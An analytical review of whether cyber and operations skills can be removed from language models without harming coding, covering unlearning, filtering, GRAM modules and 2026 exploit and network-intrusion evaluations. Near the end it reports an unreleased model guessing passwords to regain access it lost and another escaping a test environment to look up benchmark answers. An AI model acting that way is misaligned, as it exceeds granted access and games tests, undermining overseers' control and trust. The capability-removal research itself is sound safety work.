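Removing old functions did less measurable harm to general programming than removing coding did to Llama's arithmetic. The studies used different models, methods and tests, so the comparison can't establish that narrow targets are easier to remove without side effects, but it does count against a rule that broad targets are easier.

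Within a single experiment, damage still depends on how close the remaining knowledge is to what was removed. Su and colleagues found more damage on the same subject than on other subjects, and DeepSeek-Coder's choices in similar code changed even though its general score held up. Removing narrow targets probably worked well because they were easy to identify, since an old function has a name and a memorised file has a fixed text. It therefore helps to consider both how close a skill is to the knowledge that should stay and how easily a method can recognise it.

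By this standard, some operations skills would be easier to separate from other programming than others. Much of cloud provisioning uses commands with distinctive names, like a library's functions. A developer could probably stop a model from producing those commands without much harm to its other programming, though engineers who deploy software would lose a great deal. Secret handling would be only partly separable, because a secret manager's commands have names, but noticing a password in a log file doesn't depend on any particular command. Privilege-escalation exploits for particular flaws are fairly specialised and may be recognisable.

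The hardest skill to remove without damage is working out whether a limited role can lead to administrator rights. No distinctive kind of text teaches it, and it is very close to reviewing a policy for mistakes. None of these experiments tried to remove anything like it. A useful test would repeat the masking experiment on code models, using descriptions of permission abuse in place of biology and ordinary administration as the adjacent knowledge. It would then check how well the models repair broken deployments.

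## Whether leaving material out of training separates the skills better

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the unwanted skill. A developer who is about to train a new model can instead leave the relevant text out, or confine what the model learns from it to parts that the developer can delete afterwards. Neither option requires finding the skill inside a finished model, but the developer still has the problem of labelling the relevant text.

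The recent experiments build on *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025), which kept hazardous biology out of the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. According to Rathi and Radford, the model resisted retraining about ten times better than models with the best safeguards added after training. The study's classifier caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). Filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data.

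Four later methods are designed to filter more precisely or to make the result harder to undo. Only one, GRAM, has been used to remove anything related to computing. The other three were used to remove medicine, biology or Spanish, so they are evidence about the operations skills only by analogy.

### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues built their switchable model with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. The procedure in their main experiment was:

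1. Start with an untrained model. Each of its layers contains a large block of units that processes one token at a time. Beside each block, add a small module for every sensitive domain, a tenth of the block's size. Everything except these modules is the core.
2. Sort the training text into general text and one collection per sensitive domain.
3. On a batch of general text, run and update the core. One time in five, switch on a random module as well and update it too, so that the core learns to work with or without modules.
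4. On a batch about virology, run the core and the virology module together. Always update the module, but update the core only half the time.
5. After training, delete the modules for whatever the users shouldn't have.

A layer's output is the sum of its parts:

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the list of activations entering the layer, $E_{\text{core}}$ is the large block, $E_i$ is the module for domain $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if the developer has deleted it. The researchers also tried values of $m_i$ between 0 and 1. As they raised $m_i$, the model gradually improved on domain $i$, and its performance on general text did not change.

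Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general parameters as frozen while the model learns from sensitive text, but in this experiment, step 4 froze them only half the time. This was a compromise, because the general parameters get better at general text if they also learn from the sensitive text.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score a model by how much of an ordinary training run would have produced the same performance. They first train a baseline model on everything and record its loss on each domain as training proceeds. If $L_i(s)$ is the baseline's loss on domain $i$ after $s$ steps, the compute ratio of a model $M$ is

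$$\text{CR}(M, i) = \frac{L_i^{-1}(\ell_M)}{L_i^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}$$

where $\ell_M$ and $\ell_{\text{baseline}}$ are the final losses of the two models on that domain, and $L_i^{-1}$ converts a loss back into a number of steps.

Suppose the baseline's loss on cybersecurity papers falls in proportion to $s^{-0.1}$ and ends at 2.50. A model without its cybersecurity module has a loss of 2.57. The ratio is then

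$$\left(\frac{2.50}{2.57}\right)^{1/0.1} \approx 0.76$$

so the model predicts these papers as well as the baseline did 76% of the way through training. (The curves that the researchers fitted also have a small offset in $s$.) A difference of less than 3% in loss has become a quarter of a training run, because late in training the loss falls very slowly. An ideal model would score at least 1 on everything it should keep and 0 on everything it should lose.

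### What GRAM removed

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The general text was about 16 billion tokens, of which 83% came from educational web pages, 15% from computer code and 1% from scientific papers. The four removable domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each domain had about 40 million tokens.

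The table shows compute ratios averaged over five configurations, one that includes no sensitive domain and four that include one each. For the last column, the researchers retrained each model on about half a million tokens from each removed domain.

| Method | General text | Domains kept | Domains removed | Removed domains after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five separate models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
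| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering, then a small add-on per domain | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

The last row is the best argument for acting early. The unlearning method, which makes a model's predictions about unwanted text as uncertain as possible, appeared the most thorough at first, but nearly all of what it had removed came back when the researchers retrained the model. The other three methods held up well after retraining. GRAM needed one training run, while filtering needed five, and the difference between them on general text is within the margin of error.

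GRAM's lead over filtering on the domains it kept is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers showed GRAM the sensitive text three or four times as often as usual. They did this to compensate for a quirk in how their code combined updates, which had been lowering GRAM's scores on those domains.

The four domains also differed considerably, which the average doesn't show. Roland and colleagues report that a model with only its virology module switched on scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity, so GRAM removed cybersecurity least. Switching on all four modules brought the cybersecurity score back to 0.95.

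GRAM's design is probably not the cause. The add-on method starts from a model that has never trained on the cybersecurity papers, and it still scored 0.72 on them with only the virology add-on active. A model can evidently learn from other text most of what the baseline could predict in those papers. Some of that is general knowledge of English and scientific papers, which would help equally with nuclear physics. The rest may be knowledge of computing from the web pages and code, though two domains are too few to be confident of this.

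By contrast, removing the Lisp module left the model almost unable to predict Lisp, even though it had trained on 2.4 billion tokens of code in other languages. Lisp looks very unlike most programming languages, so this fits the pattern that recognisable targets are easier to remove. We can't tell how the removal affected the model's other programming languages, because the score for general text pools them with web pages and papers.

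### What the cybersecurity module didn't contain

However, according to the paper's appendix on data, the cybersecurity text consisted entirely of research papers on security and cryptography, networking, and operating systems. One sentence that Roland and colleagues use to show the module at work defines a measure of how often an attack makes a "victim model" misclassify something. Fooling a machine-learning system in this way has very little to do with gaining root access from an ordinary login.

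The core kept 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, 60 times as much text as the cybersecurity papers. Lisp was the only programming language the researchers removed. Public code is full of installation scripts that change file permissions, programs that fetch a database password when they start, and files that describe cloud servers and the roles attached to them. The educational web pages probably included Linux tutorials too. Deleting the cybersecurity module therefore probably left most of the operations skills in place, so the good score on general text doesn't show that those skills can be removed without harming other abilities.

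The researchers sorted text by source and subject, so the module also took in harmless papers, such as work on operating-system design. A developer who sorted by danger would have to review the scripts and tutorials as well as the papers and decide which belong in a module.

Leaving the removable material out of the core's training would probably make the core somewhat worse at its other skills. In a smaller experiment, Roland and colleagues trained GRAM on children's stories, with four removable topics, such as alien encounters, and 44 others in the core. When the core never learned from the removable topics, it scored 0.90 on its own topics and 0.69 on the removed ones. When it always learned from them, the scores were 0.97 and 0.89. Stories on the removable topics therefore helped the model with other stories, and installation scripts probably help at least as much with a model's other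 programming.

A fair test for the operations skills would route scripts, infrastructure files and administrators' guides into their own modules and report the score on the remaining code separately, because the damage should appear there.

### When labels are missing

The half-labelled test described earlier is especially relevant because nobody could label every passage about passwords and permissions in a large collection of code. In models of 400 million parameters, GRAM reduced the compute ratio on the removed domains to 0.60, while filtering reduced it to 0.85 and the add-on method did no better than filtering. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two 0.99. GRAM's lower score on the removed domains is the clearest advantage that anyone has shown for modules over plain filtering. After retraining, however, GRAM rose to 0.76 and filtering stayed at 0.85, so nearly two thirds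 of the gap disappeared. Filtering had little left to recover, since those models had already read about ten million tokens on each domain. The researchers also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much of a skill leaks out of the removable part of a model. They used selective gradient masking, the technique used to train the six models in the entanglement experiment, but they deleted the reserved parameters after training. They trained their models on children's stories in English and Spanish and aimed to remove the Spanish.

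In one run, the researchers left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, which is a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed at or below 2% even with 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more.

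However, English and Spanish are very easy to tell apart, and in both experiments the researchers removed labels at random. Labelling errors for operations skills would be systematic. Someone who doesn't think of cloud role definitions as security material will leave all of them unlabelled, so there will be no labelled examples to draw that kind of text into the module. Roland and colleagues list non-random errors among the questions they still want to study.

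Wrong labels are also a problem for token filtering. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, even though medicine has a distinctive vocabulary.

### What neighbouring subjects lose

Leaving material out of training also harms knowledge of related subjects. Shilov and colleagues showed this by removing knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared their method with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

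The table shows compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means that the ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less computation.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | About 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Strict filter | About 95% | 67% | −15% |

The negative numbers are improvements. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the ordinary one, so more of their training was on other subjects.

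As in the entanglement experiment, the neighbouring subjects in the middle column are the best guide to what software engineering would lose. Masking's penalty on those subjects was more than seven times its penalty on history and culture, and even the weak filter carried some penalty. At any given level of performance on the neighbouring subjects, masking removed more biology than either filter. But a developer who wanted to limit the damage to engineering would probably prefer the weak filter and accept that some of the unwanted skill remains.

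Masking can also weaken the full model for people who are supposed to have it. Before the deletion, the masked model had an 85% penalty on biology because only a small part of it had been free to learn the subject. Looser masking fixed most of this, and GRAM's modules did not have the problem. This matters if a company wants to switch the operations skills back on for its paying engineers.

Rathi and Radford's token filtering did less harm. After instruction training, their 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their biology scores fell slightly, and their scores on other sciences and the humanities didn't change noticeably. This separation of medicine from biology is about the best between neighbouring subjects in this literature. But the researchers say filtering is "hard to get right" for material with both good and bad uses. They remove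 text that contains medical knowledge, assuming that the same text produces medical ability. That assumption is much less certain for the skill of working out what access a cloud role can lead to.

They also found that models can learn to refuse questions about a subject left out of their training. After the same refusal training, a model with the medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many ordinary requests. But it was worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. A model without the operations skills might learn to refuse anything about permissions and be unable to tell an audit from an intrusion.

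### Training against the removed material

A filter only withholds text. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also use some of the withheld text to push the model away from the subject while it trains. Their target was again medicine, in models of up to about a billion parameters. The method has four steps:

1. Rank web pages by how medical they are, and remove the top pages until they make up 20% of all tokens.
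2. Take the most medical quarter of what was removed as the forget set.
3. Train normally on the remaining pages. After every 50 steps, take one step of reversed training on the forget set.
4. Keep separate records of past updates for the two kinds of step. When the researchers let the two share their records, the damage to biology was many times greater.

In the largest model, filtering alone raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27, to biology questions by 0.44 and to general questions by 0.03. With DETER, the increases were 4.09, 0.59 and 0.16. The reversed steps roughly tripled the damage to medicine and added about a third to the damage to biology, which is a good tradeoff if the goal is to remove medical knowledge. In the smallest model, they doubled the damage to biology.

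DETER's main appeal is its resistance to retraining. The largest filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to match the unfiltered model on such papers, while the DETER model needed 2.09 million, 20 times as many. That is still only about 0.01% of the amount of text used to train the model, and anyone with the model's parameters and a modest budget could retrain it on that much.

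The number of tokens needed to catch up also depends heavily on the test. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens to catch up on biology, though it was a quarter of the size. They tested on Wikipedia, which their unfiltered model had trained on. Glarou and Jaggi tested on research papers, while their unfiltered model had trained on web pages, so some of what the model learned in retraining may have been the style of a medical paper. The ratios within each study are more useful than the token counts.

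Labelling mistakes would do more harm under DETER. If a filter wrongly drops an administrator's guide to sudo, the model misses one guide among many, whereas putting that guide in the forget set repeatedly trains the model to be bad at the material in it. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge this danger but have not measured how sensitive the method is to such mistakes.

### Larger models

All four groups found that their methods improved with scale. Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training text in proportion. When they kept only virology, the average score on the three removed domains fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest. Filtering also reached 0.42 at the largest size. The score on general text rose from 0.92 to 0.96. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn how language works, which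 any text can teach, while larger ones learn more about specific subjects.

Scores after retraining fell even faster, from 1.09 to 0.45. Part of that decline came from the test's design, because the retraining text stayed at half a million tokens per domain while the training text grew a hundredfold. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They don't break the scaling results down by domain, so the trend for cybersecurity alone is unknown.

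Rathi and Radford report a far bigger effect. An unfiltered model could match the loss of their largest token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead of individual tokens gave a factor of only about 30. GRAM's score of 0.42 corresponds to a factor of 2.4. The two groups calculated their figures differently, but they also did very different amounts of filtering. Rathi and Radford filtered the whole training collection token by token, while Roland and colleagues set aside four labelled collections and don't report searching the web pages for similar material. Token-by-token filtering of the whole collection would probably remove far more of the operations skills. It would also mean filtering every script and manual in the training data, and the model would lose some coding ability as a result.

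All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The tests of GRAM measured only how well models predict text, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would remain after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The scaling results also compare each filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size. That gap grows with model size, but Roland and colleagues point out that the larger filtered models were still better at the removed domains than the smaller ones in absolute terms.

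## Whether general competence brings the skills back

The models in the filtering experiments were far too small to run a server, so they can't show whether a capable engineer would work out the missing skills anyway, as the re-derivation argument predicts. Two companies have since released much larger models after leaving out some cyber training. Anthropic avoided training two of its Claude models on cyber tasks, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed security material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. All of these models had probably already been trained on plenty of text about attacks, so they can only show whether attack skills stay low when a developer stops teaching them and keeps improving everything else.

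The answer differs for finding flaws, for turning flaws into exploits, and for getting through a network with other people's credentials.

### Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5

Anthropic describes its attempt to reduce the cyber abilities of Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, as an experiment. The Decoder reported a large improvement in coding, but that doesn't show whether the experiment worked. Opus 4.7 was weaker at attacks than Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, which could explain the difference by itself.

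Anthropic avoided training Opus 4.8 and then Opus 5, released in July, on cyber tasks. Comparing the two is useful because Opus 5 is much better at software engineering. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's performance on Frontier-Bench, which includes software engineering tasks, and came within half a per cent of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a coding test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different blocks, so Mythos 5 codes about as well as Opus 5. It is also better at attacks, which makes it a good comparison.

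In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic compares the three models on several tests, with its own blocks switched off:

- *OSS-Fuzz*, which Anthropic built, covers about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects. An entry point is a place where testing tools feed odd input into a program to see whether it breaks. The model gets no hint about where a flaw might be. It scores 0.2 for a crash caused by a memory error, and up to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next.
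- *ExploitBench* uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a vulnerable version and the patch, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. There are 16 milestones, ending in arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run whatever the attacker likes. Anthropic made 410 attempts with each model: five per flaw in each of two set-ups.
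- *Firefox 147* starts from 50 groups of crashes that an earlier Claude model found in that version of the browser. The model gets five attempts to turn each group into an exploit, with the browser's outer layer of protection removed.
- *CyScenarioBench* tests whole operations, in which the model has to plan and carry out many dependent steps on a simulated network. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

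The last column of the table divides Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8 by Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap that Opus 5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any score above zero | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| ExploitBench: average share of milestones reached | 40% | 70% | 78% | 79% |
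| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 improved most fully at finding flaws. It found a way to crash roughly 660 of the 830 OSS-Fuzz targets, about twice as many as Opus 4.8 and almost exactly as many as Mythos 5. This would make sense if finding flaws is mostly good debugging. A programmer who traces a crash to a line that writes past the end of allocated memory has found a vulnerability, even without looking for one.

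Opus 5 produced about fifty times as many complete V8 exploits as Opus 4.8, even though Anthropic avoided cyber tasks in training both models. This suggests that leaving out attack practice may not keep a model bad at building exploits.

Still, Opus 5 built fewer exploits than Mythos 5 while coding about as well, so something besides coding ability must matter. The OSS-Fuzz comparison, 4 for Opus 5 against 13 for Mythos 5, is the most striking and the least reliable. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would turn up about one time in twenty. The Firefox result is much more reliable. That test supplies the crashes, so it doesn't measure how well the models find flaws, although Anthropic reads the result as another sign that Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding them. Both models usually got the first foothold in an exploit (87% of attempts for Opus 5 and 90%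 for Mythos 5), but Opus 5 failed to finish much more often.

The comparison can't establish that cyber practice is the missing ingredient, though it is the obvious candidate. Anthropic charges half as much for Opus 5 as for Fable 5, so Mythos 5 may simply be larger than Opus 5. Carlini and colleagues also attributed the exploit skill of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, to general improvements.

The increase from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is also harder to interpret because Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026, so its training text may include public analyses of some of the flaws in these tests. That would inflate its scores on ExploitBench and Firefox 147 more than on OSS-Fuzz, where the model is given no hint about which flaw to look for.

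Opus 5.5 followed in September. It matched or exceeded Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, a later Mythos model, on every cyber test reported in its system card. It was also better at software engineering. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes asking models to cut the loading time of every page in a web application. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 made smaller improvements and changed how the application behaved. If Anthropic was still avoiding cyber tasks in training, general competence closed the remaining exploit gap in about two months. Otherwise, the new scores don't show whether general competence brings the skills back.

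Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, the model that managed two V8 exploits in 410 attempts. Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on Opus 5.5 lacking attack skills, but customers with risky requests get a model that is weaker at nearly everything. If Anthropic knew how to make a model that was strong at software engineering but lacked attack skills, it would serve those customers better.

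### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without security material

Moonshot's case is closer to an experiment, because the company trained one version with the security material and one without it. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model from October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3, its predecessor, with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Much of this post-training was reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

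*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened to the model's hacking ability. Moonshot noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as the company scaled up this training. It traced the rise to security content in the general data for mid-training (a stage between the first pass over ordinary text and the final training) and to a set of security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, the company removed security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

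The version with the material had some training in security, because it had practised security tasks and earned rewards for solving them. The released version had practised them less or not at all. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, but that may be true only of the company's intentions.

Moonshot then tested both versions in-house on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the usual protections enabled. This test is closer to the operations skills than attacking a browser, because an ordinary program that takes over the kernel has escalated its privileges about as far as it can.

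The version with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

Whether the removal looks effective depends on the measure. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19.0%. But the score still rose by 47.7 points over K3, about 83% of the 57.2-point gain there would have been without the removal.

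That percentage is a bit too pessimistic about removal, because three attempts push good models towards the ceiling. Suppose, as a rough approximation, that all the tasks are equally hard, that attempts are independent, and that K3 had three attempts as well. If $s$ is the share of tasks solved within three attempts, the chance of success in a single attempt is

$$p = 1 - (1 - s)^{1/3}$$

This gives about 54% for the version with the material, 43% for the released version and 13% for K3. On this scale, removing the material eliminated a little more than a quarter of the gain over K3.

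A bigger worry is that the test may be small. Constantin also gives a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model. To the nearest tenth of a per cent, the four scores equal 19, 17, 7 and 18 out of 21. They would also fit a test with 42 or 63 tasks, but if there were only 21, removing the material lowered the score by just two tasks. Two equally skilled models could easily differ by that much. The improvement over K3 would be ten tasks, which is hard to attribute to luck. It is therefore safer to conclude that most of the gain survived than that the failure rate doubled.

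K3.1 Pro also starts from K3, so leaving material out of the new training couldn't erase what K3 had already learned about exploits. The coding tasks probably teach some of these skills too. Finding the cause of a memory error isn't security material by most people's definition, but it is good practice for the first half of developing an exploit. Removing every such task would also remove a lot of ordinary debugging, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

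GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, improved in a similar way. According to Xataka's *Z.ai entrenó GLM-5.3 para programar mejor*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai deliberately included data and exercises on discovering vulnerabilities in the extra post-training. On CyberGym, where the model only has to reproduce a known flaw by causing a crash, the score rose from 77.2% to 84.5%. On ExploitBench it rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-building tasks, the number completed in two hours rose from 29 to 105. The gains were larger at the later stages of exploitation and came faster than Z.ai had expected. Because the training included vulnerability exercises, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from coding practice and how much from cyber practice. Moonshot's comparison suggests that coding practice could account for much of it.

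#### What the removal did to coding

Measuring the effect on software engineering would require a coding score for the version that kept the security material, and that score is missing. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro, the released model, scored 61.2% on its in-house test of long coding tasks, up from 55.95% for K3. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents carry out realistic work on a command line, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The comparison Maier describes, between versions with and without the security material, covers only the exploit test.

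The effect of the removal on coding ability is therefore unknown. If the version without the removal also scored 61.2% on the long coding tasks, the removal did not reduce performance there. If that version scored 63%, the removal took away about a quarter of the improvement over K3, a share similar to the loss in exploit building on the single-attempt scale. Moonshot already has both versions and could settle this by running its own coding tests once more, ideally with a separate score for tasks that involve permissions and secrets.

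The published scores show that removing this much security material doesn't necessarily ruin a model's software engineering, since this model is one of the best coding models available. But the result is only modestly reassuring, because the model also kept most of its exploit-building skill.

Moonshot's stated aim was limited. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as saying it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, a model that solves 81% of the tasks is acceptable as long as stronger ones are already available. DeepSeek's open model did better on Moonshot's own test, so an intruder who finds K3.1 Pro slightly lacking can use DeepSeek's instead.

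### Kimi K3 could code but built no V8 exploits

K3, released in July 2026, looks like better evidence that the skills can be separated. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on 20 on average.

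Yet its coding scores were close to those of the leading models. The coding rows in the table come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The ExploitBench figures come from the two institutes for K3 and from Anthropic for the Claude models, and the testers may have used somewhat different settings.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 67.5 | 59.0 | 70.0 |
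| ProgramBench (coding) | 77.8 | 71.9 | 76.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| FrontierSWE (coding) | 81.2 | 66.7 | 86.6 |
| ExploitBench (share of milestones) | 32 | 40 | 78, tested as Mythos 5 |

K3 beat Opus 4.8 on all four coding tests but did worse on ExploitBench. It roughly matched Fable 5 on two of the coding tests but was far behind on exploits. This pattern would be very surprising if coding skill automatically brought exploit-building skill with it.

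K3's zero in 41 attempts is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model with Opus 4.8's success rate, about one completed exploit in 200 attempts, would most likely score zero too. K3 also solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, which includes different software and gives the model a hint. So K3 could build some exploits, but it didn't get all the way through V8's protections.

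There are several explanations for the gap between its coding and its exploits, and they have quite different implications.

One is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3, and it treats K3's weak cyber results as support for the accusation. Anthropic's blocks stop Fable 5 from answering many cyber requests, so training data copied from its answers would contain a lot of excellent engineering and very few exploits. If this happened, K3 is an accidental version of the experiment that supporters of removal want, in which a model learns to program from examples with most of the attacks taken out. It would be fairly good evidence that engineering can improve faster than exploit building. But the distillation is only an allegation,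 and it would account for only part of the training data. According to NVIDIA, Moonshot's model card doesn't disclose the pretraining datasets, so outsiders can't check what else K3 was trained on.

A more ordinary explanation is that K3 was weaker in general than its coding scores suggest. The Decoder notes that independent testing also found its mathematics well behind the leading models. Exploiting V8 takes a long chain of exact reasoning, and one wrong step ruins the result, so it is more like hard mathematics than like fixing a typical bug. If so, the missing exploits need no special explanation, and K3 should begin to produce them as it improves.

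The test conditions may also have lowered K3's scores. The two institutes call their results preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Better prompting or a larger budget might have raised the scores, but the test conditions are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 0 and 20 exploits.

Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from the same base as K3, adding a lot of post-training without the security material it had identified. The success rate on its exploit test rose from 33.3% to 81.0%. A few months of further training mostly removed whatever had held K3 back, at least for the software in that test. This fits the second explanation well but doesn't rule out distillation, since a model that lacked exploits in its early examples could have made up for them through its own coding practice. In that case, the separation was real but temporary.

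### Credentials and movement through a network

Most of the operations skills don't involve building an exploit for a browser engine. An intruder or an agent can often get further with a reused password or a badly configured account than with a memory error. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks are a better test of these skills. In findings published by Anthropic, the Institute says it builds the networks with weaknesses that real ones often have, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials.

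Its main network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines in four separate sections. The attack has 32 steps, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts inside the network with an objective. According to TechInformed, the steps include compromising the system that automatically builds and delivers the company's software, and finally removing data. The later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so an agent that reaches step 16 has done less than half the work.

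K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has initial access. So a model that built no complete exploit on ExploitBench could still take over a network, at least occasionally. Removing only advanced exploit building would not have prevented that.

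Opus 5 built 25% fewer V8 exploits than Mythos 5, but it completed "The Last Ones" in eight of ten attempts, which the Institute judged comparable to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. This also suggests that general competence brings the skills back, since ordinary knowledge of systems seems to be enough for a capable agent to carry out this kind of attack. The agent needs to read configuration, keep track of which account can reach which machine, try something else when a step fails, and keep working for hours, all of which a difficult deployment also requires.

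The match is less close when the network is better defended. A newer network, "Doing Life", adds antivirus software on every machine, switches off old protocols and requires signed traffic. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 on its best attempt, further than any other model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. The simulated networks in CyScenarioBench also have monitoring that responds to the intruder and employees with varying security awareness. On that benchmark, Opus 5 closed only 41% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. This estimate is rough because there are only nine challenges, but it suggests that general training had not fully given Opus 5 the skills to work around defenders who react. "The Last Ones" does not test those skills, because it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

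The smaller models also suggest that exploit building and multi-stage attacks are partly separate skills. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 achieved code execution in four of 410 runs against known V8 flaws, slightly more than Opus 4.8, though the difference could be chance. But on a test of multi-stage operations that appears to be CyScenarioBench, a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3% of the challenges, while Opus 4.8 had completed 24.4%. Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1% and Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%, so within one family of models this ability rose steeply with overall strength.

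Agents may need less skill than even these tests require to take access nobody gave them. During internal use at Anthropic, a service accidentally logged out an unfinished version of Opus 5, and the model tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions, or to enter a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and says they were aimed at finishing the user's task. According to Constantin, K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

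Guessing a common password takes almost no technical knowledge. Anyone who has set up a new router knows enough to try it, and no plausible forget set or filter would remove that knowledge from a model. The developer has more influence over whether the model tries. Anthropic reports that in simulated scenarios, including some based on real incidents, Opus 5.5 is much less likely than the company's other recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given. It is also at least as good as Opus 5 on all the cyber tests in its system card. These results suggest that this kind of overreach can decline while the skill behind it grows.

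## Whether the tests measure the skills in question

Developers released their 2026 models with detailed scores for attacks and for coding, but hardly any for the work that falls between them, such as fixing a permission, rotating a key or repairing a cloud configuration. The unlearning and filtering experiments have the same gap. Their evidence that a model kept its coding or general ability is usually that it still answers multiple-choice questions, or still predicts text, about as well as before.

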